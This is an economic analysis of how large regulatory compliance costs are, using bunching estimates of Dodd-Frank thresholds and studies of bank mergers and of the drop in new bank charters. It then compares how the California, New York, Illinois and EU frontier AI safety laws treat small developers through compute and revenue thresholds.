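The two sources don't establish how high the costs are. Bankers in the 2025 CSBS survey attributed 13 percent of their personnel expense to compliance, about ten times the average share in the payroll study. Much of that gap may come from different definitions of compliance costs. A banker would probably count a compliance officer's whole salary, whereas the payroll method counts about a third.

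### How bunching reveals a cost

When extra duties begin at $10 billion in assets, a bank that would otherwise have $10.2 billion can avoid them by staying slightly smaller. This means giving up some profit, so the bank will only do it if the duties would cost more. The more profit banks are willing to give up, the more expensive the duties must be. The main part of Alvero, Ando and Xiao's study uses this reasoning, which could apply to any law with a size threshold, including AI laws.

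The economists used the 2001 to 2019 accounts of banks with at least $1 billion in assets. They first counted the banks just above and just below several round asset sizes. In the table, a ratio of 1 means equal numbers of banks on each side, and a ratio below 1 means fewer banks above than below.

| Asset size | Extra Dodd-Frank duties begin here | Ratio before the act | Ratio after the act |
|---|---|---|---|
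| $10 billion | Yes | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| $20 billion | No | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| $30 billion | No | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| $40 billion | No | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| $50 billion | Yes | 0.71 | 0.46 |

There were once about as many banks just above $10 billion as just below it, but the number above fell to less than half the number below. The ratio also fell at $50 billion, where banks faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan for their own orderly failure. At sizes that brought no new duties, the ratio changed less, rising at some and falling at others, so a general preference for round numbers does not explain the pattern.

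To estimate a cost from this pattern, Alvero and colleagues needed to know how much profit a bank loses by staying small. In their model, a bank's margin on each dollar of assets is the interest it charges on loans minus what it pays for funds. To grow, the bank has to pay more to attract funds, which lowers the margin. Its most profitable size is the point beyond which the lower margin outweighs the gain from having more assets.

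Now consider the bank that is exactly indifferent between stopping at the threshold and growing past it. For this bank, the profit it would lose by staying small equals the cost of the extra duties. Let d be the natural logarithm of its preferred size divided by the threshold. The cost of the duties as a share of profit, written τ, is then

τ = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

Here e^(−d) is the fraction of its preferred assets that the bank keeps when it stops at the threshold, and (1 + d) is the factor by which its margin rises because it needs less funding. The economists estimated that the indifferent bank at the $10 billion line would have preferred $10.97 billion in assets. By stopping at $10 billion, it gives up 8.9 percent of those assets but earns a margin that is 9.3 percent higher. Its profit is 0.9113 × 1.0929, or about 0.996, of what it could have been, a loss of roughly 0.4 percent, so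 the duties must cost about that much.

Nobody can observe the size a bank would have preferred without the thresholds, so the economists assumed that bank sizes would follow a power law, a smooth curve with many small banks and a few very large ones. They also allowed for fluctuations in assets, since deposits come and go and the duties define a bank's size in slightly different ways. They searched for the cost that best reproduced the actual distribution of bank sizes between 2010 and 2018.

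### The estimates in dollars

The duties that begin at $10 billion turned out to cost the equivalent of a 0.41 percent tax on a bank's annual profit. Those that begin at $50 billion cost a further 0.11 percent, which makes 0.52 percent for a bank subject to both. Banks in the data earned an average annual profit of 1.6 percent of assets, so the yearly cost for a bank with $50 billion in assets is

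$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% = $4.16 million

This would pay for 52 compliance officers at $80,000 each. The same calculation for a bank with $10 billion in assets, using 0.41 percent, gives about $660,000, or eight officers.

The $4.16 million figure assumes that the duties beginning at $10 billion cost five times as much at a bank five times as large, because the model treats the cost as a percentage of profit. If those duties instead cost a fixed $660,000 at any size, the total for a $50 billion bank would be about $1.5 million. Bunching reveals the cost of the duties only near the threshold, so it can't show whether that cost has economies of scale.

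### Placebo tests and the 2018 relief law

Alvero and colleagues tested their method on the years before Dodd-Frank and on bank sizes at which no new duties began. In both cases, the estimated cost should be zero if the method works. They also repeated the estimate after a 2018 law relaxed some of the rules.

| Asset size | Period | Estimated cost, % of profit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
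| $10 billion | 2010–2018 | 0.405 | 0.066 |
| $50 billion | 2010–2018 | 0.106 | 0.046 |
| $10 billion | 2001–2007, before the act | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| $50 billion | 2001–2007, before the act | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| $20 billion | 2010–2017, no new duties | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| $40 billion | 2010–2017, no new duties | 0.008 | 0.071 |
| $10 billion | 2018–2019, after the relief law | 0.219 | 0.095 |
| $50 billion | 2018–2019, after the relief law | 0.003 | 0.012 |

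The evidence at the $10 billion threshold is strong. The estimate there is about 80 times the estimate for the years before the act, and a different assumption about the distribution of bank sizes lowers it only to 0.34 percent. Leaving out the first one, two or three years after the act, when banks might still have been adjusting, gives estimates between 0.43 and 0.46 percent.

The evidence is weaker at $50 billion, where there are fewer banks. The estimate is only slightly more than twice its standard error. The placebo test at $40 billion is so imprecise that it could easily have missed a cost of 0.11 percent.

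The results after 2018 fit the relief law's changes. The law ended the stress-test requirement for most banks with $10 billion to $250 billion in assets but kept the cap on debit card fees, so the cost at $10 billion should have fallen without disappearing. The estimate fell by about half, but it covers only six quarters, and the standard errors are large enough that chance could explain the drop. At $50 billion, the estimated cost almost vanished.

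Alvero and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023, with the same main figures as the 2021 draft and the same conclusion, that the costs are substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates.

### Why the estimated cost is so low

The estimated cost of the rules is low, even though a bank gives up almost 9 percent of its size to avoid them, because in the model a bank near its most profitable size loses very little profit by being somewhat smaller. Similarly, a shop that has chosen its prices well loses little by changing them slightly.

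This makes the result sensitive to the assumed shape of the profit curve. If a smaller bank earned no better margin, the indifferent bank would lose 8.9 percent of its profit by stopping at $10 billion, and the same bunching would imply a cost more than twenty times the estimated 0.41 percent of profit. That case cannot be right, because a bank whose margin never shrank would have no reason to stop growing. But the true curve could be steeper than the model's. A bank that stays small may have to turn away good customers or delay an expansion it has already paid for, and either would mean it finds the duties more expensive than 0.41 percent of profit.

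The estimate also includes costs that aren't usually counted as compliance costs. The cap on debit card fees reduces a bank's revenue, so a bank would have reason to stay below the threshold even if following the rule took no work. The estimate also subtracts any private benefit a bank gets from complying, such as cheaper funding because investors trust its disclosures. The 0.41 percent is therefore a net figure for everything that changes at the threshold, and the cost of staff, systems and advisers is an unknown part of it.

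### What bunching says about the surveys

Alvero and colleagues compared their result with other estimates of what Dodd-Frank cost banks, converted to a share of net income. The estimates were 9.9 percent from a *Bank Director* magazine survey of 10 banks, 1.8 percent from the American Action Forum, a think tank, and 0.9 percent from JPMorgan and Citigroup figures. The economists see the gap as consistent with claims that banks inflate their costs to lobby for lighter rules.

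Some banks may well do so, but the comparison doesn't show it because the estimates cover different duties. The list of surveys also includes the Minneapolis Fed's figure of 1.1 percent, which comes from a simulation that used an assumed number of hires and covered only banks with less than $1 billion in assets.

Bunching measures only the cost of the *extra* duties above a threshold. A rule that applies to every bank gives no bank a reason to shrink from $10.2 billion to $9.9 billion in assets, so bunching does not capture its cost. A bank with $100 million in assets is far below the threshold, and the study excludes banks that small. Its compliance costs come from the basic rules on lending, money laundering and consumer protection that bankers describe in the surveys. The St. Louis Fed's estimate that compliance took 24 percent of community banks' net income in 2016 may be too high, but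 a cost of 0.41 percent for a few additional duties at much larger banks does not refute it.

Bunching can also produce large estimates. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, used it to estimate that complying with disclosure and governance rules costs the median listed US company a total of 4.1 percent of its market value. A lasting 0.41 percent tax on a bank's profit would lower the bank's value by about 0.41 percent, so the cost for listed companies is roughly ten times as large. Even so, Ewens and colleagues found that higher regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

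Alvero and colleagues also used their model to simulate the banking industry with and without the threshold duties. The duties lowered the value of banks by 0.22 percent, about 3 percent of the actual decline after the crisis, and reduced the number of banks by 0.18 percent. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets gained only about 0.02 percentage points of market share, because medium-sized banks held back their growth and fewer small banks entered. The simulation covers only the duties that start at $10 billion and $50 billion, so it does not show how many banks disappeared because of the rules that Dodd-Frank applied to banks of every size.

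## Whether Dodd-Frank sped up the decline in the number of banks

The number of US banks was falling long before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. *Community Banks* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites FDIC research showing that the number held steady for decades and then fell by about 66 percent between 1980 and 2013. The fall began as states and Congress relaxed limits on where banks could operate, which made it easier for banks to buy others across state lines. In *The State and Fate of Community Banking*, Lux and Greene (2015) counted 10,329 community banks in mid-1994 and 6,094 in mid-2014.

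A continuing decline after 2010 therefore needs no new explanation, but a faster one would.

### Failures, mergers and missing new banks

The number of banks falls when more banks disappear through failures and mergers than open. GAO also counts consolidations, in which a holding company combines banks it already owns.

| Community banks | 2001–2009 | 2010 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in number | 16% | 24% |
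| Mergers, share of exits | 66% | 64% |
| Consolidations, share of exits | 25% | 14% |
| Failures, share of exits | 7% | 18% |
| New banks | 814 | 10 |

The later decline was clearly faster than the earlier one, though GAO calls the two similar. It took the number of banks from about 7,000 to about 5,300. Failures contributed, and more than two-thirds of them came in 2010 and 2011, just after the financial crisis. Mergers made up about the same share of exits as in the earlier decline.

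The biggest change was in new banks, with about 90 opening each year before 2010 and about one a year afterwards. If banks had kept opening at the earlier rate, there would have been roughly 600 to 700 more by mid-2017, and the total number would have fallen by about 15 percent, much as it did in the previous period. This slightly overstates the difference, because some of those new banks would have failed or merged. In *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015) looked at 2007 to 2013, when the number of independent commercial banks fell by 14 percent, and similarly attributed most of the fall to the sharp drop in bank openings.

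The decline after 2010 was concentrated among small banks. The number with less than $300 million in assets fell by 31 percent, while the number of community banks with $1 billion or more rose by 6 percent. Economies of scale in compliance would produce this pattern, but so would economies of scale in any other part of a bank's business. Some banks also left the small group by growing past $300 million.

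### Market share before and after the act

In one of the best-known cases against Dodd-Frank, Lux and Greene calculated that community banks' share of US banking assets fell by 6 percent between mid-2006 and mid-2010, and by more than 12 percent between mid-2010 and mid-2014. The share held by banks with $1 billion or less in assets fell by 19 percent in the later period. Community banks' share was shrinking about twice as fast after the act as during the crisis, and Lux and Greene thought that complex and poorly coordinated regulation was accelerating consolidation.

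Their longer series makes the speed-up look less unusual. Community banks' share of banking assets fell from about 41 percent in 1994 to 18 percent in 2014, an average fall of about 4 percent a year. After mid-2010 the share fell by a little over 3 percent a year, which is slower than that average and looks fast only compared with 2006 to 2010, when it fell by about 1.5 percent a year. Working backwards from the 2014 figure puts the share at about 22 percent in 2006, so most of the loss happened before either the crisis or the act.

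In *Size Matters* (Credit Slips, 2015), the law professor Adam Levitin disputed the argument from timing. He argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's first major rules could hardly have caused a loss of market share that began in 2010, because the bureau did not complete them until January 2013 and they took effect in January 2014. He added that community banks' total assets were growing, though more slowly than those of the big banks, and that Dodd-Frank exempted small banks from several of its provisions. He thought the real problem was scale, because credit cards and home mortgages depend on marketing, data and software that cost less per customer at a large bank, with or without new rules.

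A decline in the number of banks after Dodd-Frank passed in 2010 doesn't by itself show that the law caused it. Jeff Sovern illustrated this on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog by joking that Dodd-Frank must also have caused law school applications to drop by more than 40,000 since 2010.

A reader of Levitin's post replied that markets can react to a rule before it takes effect. Levitin answered that customers would not move their money until a bank changed its prices or service. That is a good answer for market share, but less so for mergers and new banks. Someone deciding whether to sell or start a bank has to consider costs years ahead, and could well respond to a law as soon as it passes.

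Lux and Greene also cited Minneapolis Fed research finding that consolidation tended to rise in the five years after major banking laws. The researchers warned that a link was difficult to confirm. Congress often passes such laws after a banking crisis, and a crisis leaves many weak banks looking for a buyer even without a new law.

### Whether there were more mergers than expected

GAO tried to estimate how many mergers would have happened without Dodd-Frank. It used data from 2003 to 2009 to model how mergers depended on the national economy, local markets and each bank's characteristics. It then used the model to forecast mergers for 2010 to 2016 from conditions in those years. A change after 2009, such as a new regulatory burden, should appear as a gap between the forecast and the actual number.

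Mergers exceeded the model's forecast by 20 percent on average, and by between 23 and 31 percent from 2013 to 2016. The timing fits the arrival of the mortgage rules. But the actual number was within the model's margin of error in all years except one, so the excess could be due to chance. GAO also listed other possible causes, including the supply of banks available to buy and the wish for economies of scale of any kind.

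If regulation caused the whole excess, it would account for about 200 of the 1,181 mergers between 2010 and mid-2017, and a little over a tenth of all exits. The true number could be higher, because when a bank sells after compliance has reduced its profit, the model may attribute the sale to the bank's low profit instead of to regulation.

### What shareholders gained from small mergers

If merging reduces compliance costs, mergers between small banks should have become more valuable after Dodd-Frank, and share prices should reflect this. Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis (2019), in *U.S. bank M&As in the post-Dodd-Frank Act era*, tested this with 640 mergers announced between 1990 and 2014, 83 of them after the act.

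They used an event study, which measures how share prices react to news. For each bank they estimated how its shares normally moved with the stock market, using a period that ended 21 days before the announcement. The abnormal return is the part of a day's return that this relationship does not predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β are the estimates from the earlier period. Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis added up each bank's abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after it, then averaged the buyer's and target's totals, weighted by market value. If a buyer worth $400 million loses 1 percent and a target worth $100 million gains 20 percent, together they gain $16 million, or 3.2 percent.

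When two merging banks had less than $10 billion in assets between them, their average combined gain rose from about 1.6 percent before the act to 3.4 percent after it. Larger mergers showed no such improvement. The difference between small and large mergers remained after the economists adjusted for features such as the method of payment, and grew when they compared each later deal with a similar earlier one. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the act had passed in various earlier years, or when they looked at small bank mergers outside the United States. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect merely an existing trend or a change in the world economy.

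The evidence that the extra value came from savings on compliance is weaker. Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis looked at three of the indicators that Cyree had used: average pay, salaries relative to assets, and loans per employee. After the act, small mergers improved more than larger ones only on average pay. Banks whose average pay fell more also improved their profits more, which is the study's main evidence linking compliance to the gains. Leledakis and Pyrgiotakis rightly advise caution about this link, because average pay could also fall when a merged bank needs only one chief executive, which has nothing to do with regulation.

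Another explanation is that two small banks that merge and stay below $10 billion in assets remain exempt from the extra duties their larger competitors face. Investors may have valued that advantage as well as, or instead of, any saving on compliance staff.

The sample also represents the disappearing banks poorly. Both banks in every deal were listed on a major stock exchange, and only 55 small deals came after the act. The average gain in those deals was $23 million, which implies the two banks were together worth roughly $670 million. A bank with $100 million in assets and no listed shares might gain more from merging, since a fixed cost takes a larger share of its budget, but the study can't show whether it does.

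### Buying other banks to cross $10 billion

Dodd-Frank could also lead to the sale of a small bank by raising costs at a larger one. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that after the act, banks slowed their growth as they approached the $10 billion threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and their return on assets fell. They then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

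Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton that the duties that begin at $10 billion in assets bring fixed costs, which a bank can spread over more assets if it grows well past the threshold. She and her colleagues found that banks near the threshold made more acquisitions after the act and paid higher premiums for them. A duty can therefore help to reduce the number of small banks, even if they are exempt from it, by giving larger banks a reason to buy them.

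Most of the banks bunched just below $10 billion seem to have been waiting for a suitable acquisition rather than planning to stay small. Of 93 banks that reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between individual banks, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Few banks have close to $10 billion in assets, so their purchases can explain only a small part of the 1,181 mergers.

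### Why bankers say they consider selling

Surveys offer more direct evidence about motives. In the 2017 CSBS survey, 85 percent of banks that were considering an acquisition offer called regulatory costs important in that decision, as Evan Sparks reported in the ABA Banking Journal. Banking Exchange's *REG Burden Hits Small Hardest* applied the figure to all bankers in the survey, a much larger group.

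The survey had 611 replies, according to CSBS's *Community Banking in the 21st Century* (2017). Sparks wrote in a later article that 11 percent of banks received an offer in 2017, so the 85 percent probably describes fewer than 70 banks. The smallest banks, where compliance costs should matter most, were also underrepresented in the replies.

Bankers could call several reasons important, so the figure doesn't show how many would have refused to sell if compliance had been cheaper. Seven in ten of those considering an offer in 2017 also cited a lack of economies of scale. In the later survey, 71 percent cited the cost of regulation, 67 percent scale and 46 percent succession, which means finding someone to run the bank when its current leaders retire.

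Regulators have found these answers hard to interpret. Michelle Bowman, a governor of the Federal Reserve, called for more study of how regulation drives consolidation, according to regreport.info's *More study needed about how 'regulatory burden' drives bank consolidation* (2019). American Banker's *More research needed into why banks decide to sell, regulators say* quoted Patrick Harker, then head of the Philadelphia Fed, who thought the banks being acquired had neither enough scale nor a specific need to serve. Julie Stackhouse of the St. Louis Fed suggested more research on succession.

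Bankers' interest in selling has not tracked their worry about regulation in recent years. In the 2025 survey, 12.4 percent of bankers said they had received and seriously considered an offer in the past year, up from 6 percent in 2024, American Banker reported. Over the same period, far fewer bankers rated regulation a major risk. Owners may have been waiting for better prices or for regulators more willing to approve mergers, so this doesn't show that compliance costs are irrelevant. It does suggest that other factors can affect the decision to sell more than compliance costs do.

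### Why founders stopped opening banks

Most of the faster decline came from a lack of new banks, so the more important question is why so few people started them. Adams and Gramlich examined this question in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), written for the Federal Reserve Board.

Low interest rates may have discouraged the founding of new banks, because a new bank's income depends heavily on current rates. It has no older loans still earning higher rates, and in its first year it keeps about 22 percent of its assets in short-term loans to other banks, compared with 4 percent at established small banks. From 1984 to 2013, the correlation between the Federal Reserve's main interest rate and the interest margin was 0.92 for new banks and 0.65 for established small ones.

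Established banks were also opening fewer branches in new markets. In 2009 the FDIC began requiring new banks to follow their approved business plans for seven years instead of three, and some in the industry blamed this change for the lack of new banks. But the change applied only to new banks, so it could not explain why established banks were opening fewer branches.

To estimate how much each cause mattered, Adams and Gramlich modelled the decision to open a bank in each US county in each year. In their model, a founder opens a bank if the expected profit is above zero:

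expected profit = local demand + interest rates + borrowers' credit risk + regulation + chance

Each term except chance stands for one or more measured variables, weighted to fit the data. Local demand, for example, includes population and income. Regulation is a set of on-off indicators, one for each major banking law. The Dodd-Frank indicator is off before 2010 and on from 2010 onward.

The economists then changed one thing at a time. These are the predictions from the version that uses data from 1999 to 2013:

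| Economic conditions | Indicator for 2010 onwards | Predicted new banks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 |
| 2013 | Off | 34 |
| 2006 | On | 9 |

In the model, moving from the economy of 2006 to that of 2013, with no change in regulation, cuts the number of new banks by 75 percent. In most other versions of the model, the cut is between 61 and 86 percent.

Switching on the indicator while keeping the healthy economy of 2006 cuts the number of new banks by 94 percent. The economic change alone cuts it by 75 percent, but the other 25 percent can't simply be attributed to regulation. The two effects add up to more than 100 percent because either change can deter the same founder. A quarter of the founders would remain after the economic change, and only about 6 percent of those would remain after the other change, which leaves about two new banks a year.

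The indicator also captures every other change around 2010 that the model omits, such as a greater fear of risk or special effects of near-zero interest rates. Adams and Gramlich concluded that regulation alone could have caused anything from none of the decline to nearly all of it.

GAO's forecasting model, by contrast, gave no sign that regulation reduced the number of new banks. Using only economic and local conditions, it predicted new banks in no more than three local markets in any year from 2010 to 2016, and the actual number was slightly higher. But the model was fitted to only seven years of data, which included the crisis, and then used to forecast a long period of unusually low interest rates, so it is hard to know how far to trust its predictions for that period.

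### Technology and regulation since 1960

Few new banks opened even after the economy recovered and interest rates rose, so something more lasting than the recession must have been keeping founders away. By July 2023 the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate above 5 percent, and community banks' operating income had risen markedly, yet only nine new banks opened that year. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, put the average for 2010 to 2024 at fewer than seven a year, compared with 185 a year from 1960 to 2006.

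The three authors, writing for the Kansas City Fed, looked for it in annual national data for 1960 to 2023. Their model is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which each factor multiplies the expected number of new banks:

expected new banks = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the factors, such as interest rates, and the b's are estimates of how strongly each one affects the result. To compare factors measured in different units, Jones and colleagues changed each one by a standard deviation, roughly the amount it typically varied over the period. The table shows the effects of these changes when all factors start at their averages, where the model predicts 182 new banks a year.

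| Change of one standard deviation | Effect on new banks per year |
|---|---|
| More private investment in information technology | −88 |
| Higher opening capital | −57 |
| More pages in the Federal Register | −34 |
| Higher share of people in the labour force | +102 |
| Higher short-term interest rates | +75 |
| Faster economic growth | +20 |

Technology has the largest effect overall, since a fall of the same size in technology investment would add 172 banks. Online banking lets an established bank serve a distant town without a branch, which removes an opportunity that a new bank might once have taken. Large banks can also spread the cost of software over more customers, so technology has economies of scale much like those in compliance.

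Regulation has a smaller effect, but the measure is crude. It is based on the length of rules in the Federal Register, which covers every federal agency, so a long rule on aircraft maintenance counts for more than a short one that transforms mortgage lending. Opening capital is also a regulatory factor, because regulators must approve a new bank's plans and may demand more capital from its founders. However, this capital is money the founders must put at risk, not spending on compliance staff, systems and advice.

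The article gives two different figures for how many new banks lighter regulation could add now. In the discussion of results, reducing both Federal Register pages and opening capital by one standard deviation adds 13 new banks a year. In the conclusion, the same change adds "only about five to six". Only the figure of 13 follows from the model. Under 2023 conditions, the model predicts 16 new banks. The cut in pages multiplies that number by about 1.23 and the cut in capital by about 1.45, which gives between 28 and 29 banks, or nearly 13 more.

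Even 13 new banks is few compared with the old average of 185, and most of the 13 come from the lower capital. Cutting Federal Register pages alone adds only four. The model also predicted 16 new banks for 2023, but nine opened, so the real gain might be smaller. Jones and colleagues add that regulators have recently adapted more rules to small banks, which a page count would not measure.

The division between technology and regulation is less certain than it looks from these numbers. The study has only 64 yearly observations for eight factors, and several of the factors rose over the same decades, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimated effects of regulation became smaller when Jones and colleagues measured technology by the spread of digital banking, and larger when they measured it by internet adoption. With internet adoption as the measure, technology also appeared to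 help new banks. When they included digital banking and technology investment together, investment was no longer statistically significant.

The accounts give some support to the view that compliance was not the main obstacle. Community banks' noninterest expense fell relative to assets after the recession and, despite a later rise, stayed below earlier levels. Adams and Gramlich also found no obvious increase up to 2013. Savings from technology could have hidden a rise in compliance costs, but a founder cares about total expense, which had not risen.

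### How much of the decline compliance costs can explain

The results for mergers and new banks allow a rough estimate of how much regulation contributed to the decline from 2010 to mid-2017. If regulation caused all of the mergers above GAO's forecast, it removed about 200 banks. If it also deterred all of the 34 new banks a year that Adams and Gramlich's model still predicts under the economic conditions of 2013, it kept about 240 more from opening over seven years. Together these make about 440 banks, roughly a quarter of the fall of 1,700.

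That estimate favors the case against regulation because it attributes to the rules everything the models leave unexplained. GAO's results are also compatible with no effect, since mergers were mostly within the margin of error and slightly more new banks opened than forecast. GAO concluded that regulation may have played a small role. Attributing between zero and a quarter of the decline in those years to regulation seems reasonable. Compliance costs would be only part of that share, alongside capital requirements and the incentives that thresholds create.

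Dodd-Frank's effect since then is harder to judge. Interest rates and growth recovered but the formation of new banks did not, so the economy now explains less of the shortage than it did in 2013. Jones and colleagues mostly blame technology, but their data don't let them firmly separate its effect from that of regulation.

No study isolates the effect of compliance costs on the number of banks, largely because Dodd-Frank coincided with the aftermath of the financial crisis. Many of its rules also applied nationwide, so there is no similar group of small US banks outside the law to use as a comparison. The threshold at $10 billion in assets allows a comparison only for much larger banks.

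Nobody records why a group of investors decided not to apply for a charter. Controlling for profit and local lending doesn't isolate Dodd-Frank's effect, because compliance costs may reduce both, and holding them constant would then remove part of that effect.

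## Which AI developers the safety laws cover

Even the smallest US banks must obey some federal rules, but state AI safety laws place no duties on a developer whose models are all below a set size. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and each measures size by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, so European law is much more likely than American law to cover a small lab. It also requires more of developers above the threshold.

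### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps such as multiplications (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company that has trained such a model, or started to train one, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

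| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Same |
| Statements about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading | Same, including statements about its own framework |
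| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | Same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Risks from using its models internally | None | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A lab that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little is in the lower tier, because money from investors isn't revenue. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish its website address, a way to contact the lab, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most developers would tell their customers these things anyway. The lab doesn't have to test the model for dangerous abilities or say how it protects the model's weights.

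If the lab releases nothing, it doesn't even have to produce the report. It still has to report critical safety incidents, and it can't make misleading statements or retaliate against whistleblowers. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

The state has few ways to enforce these lighter duties, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. However, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. A small lab owned by a rich company is treated as a large developer, because the revenue test also counts the revenue of any business that controls the lab.

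The legislature did this on purpose, citing in its findings the goal of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amended text copies California's two tiers and most of its duties (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Frontier developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The act exempts New York's colleges and universities when they do academic research.

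Large developers must also register with a new state office and pay for its work in "pro rata shares". The act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. The payment is a fixed cost if the office divides its budget equally among developers, but it rises with a developer's size if the office divides the budget by revenue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration opened in November.

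The office may add reporting requirements by rule, and Governor Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

An earlier version of the act defined large developers by their spending instead of their revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes that version as covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a company counted as a large developer once it had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A lab with $2 billion from investors and no customers could easily have met that test. When lawmakers replaced spending with revenue, they moved such a lab from the full set of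 duties to the light one.

Spending on training is a better sign than revenue of how capable a model might be, but revenue better shows whether a company can pay for compliance out of its business. A revenue test still exempts some companies that hardly need the help, since a lab with little revenue but $2 billion in the bank can afford a safety team.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers must register from January 2027, and from January 2028 must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks the company's compliance with the act, including its internal controls, but the audit does not itself test the model. California has a related law, SB 813, with a system of outside assessments that the Office of Sen. Jerry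 McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes as voluntary.

Latham & Watkins expect a compliance programme built for California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three states have in effect created a national standard. So most of the compliance cost comes with the first of the three laws a developer has to obey.

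### Attempts to override the states

A federal law could still replace these state laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its act afterwards despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls strong opposition from the administration. The privacy group EPIC has since contested each federal attempt to override the states, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November.

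Congress has considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have suspended them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, some of the same members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Its duties would also vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A small lab would probably have light duties under it too.

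### The EU's lower threshold

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though providers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

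The European threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and there is no revenue test. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list. These rules began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models that were on the European market before the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply.

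Smaller companies get some relief but are not exempt from Article 55. The act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, call for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the act says that reporting under the code should reflect a company's size. The EU's usual definition of a medium-sized company allows up to 249 staff and €50 million in turnover and doesn't limit how much capital the company has raised, so a lab with billions from investors might qualify. It would still have to evaluate its model, red-team it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

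The maximum fine is also a larger share of turnover for a small provider. The act as passed in 2024 allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 million in turnover, the maximum is 30 percent of turnover, ten times the share for a very large company. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company would probably pay much less than the maximum.

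### Testing, publishing and protecting weights

| Who is covered | Tests of the model | Published safety framework | Security of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| California and New York: large frontier developer | Those its own framework describes | Required | Framework must cover unreleased weights |
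| Illinois: large frontier developer, from 2028 | Same, with a yearly audit of compliance | Required | Framework must cover unreleased weights |
| EU: provider of a model above 10^25 operations | Evaluations and red-teaming | Not required by the act itself | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure |

Only the EU directly requires a developer to test its models. A duty to publish generally costs less to meet than a duty to test, since a company can write a document without running an experiment. If the state laws required only a document, complying with even their upper tier would be cheap.

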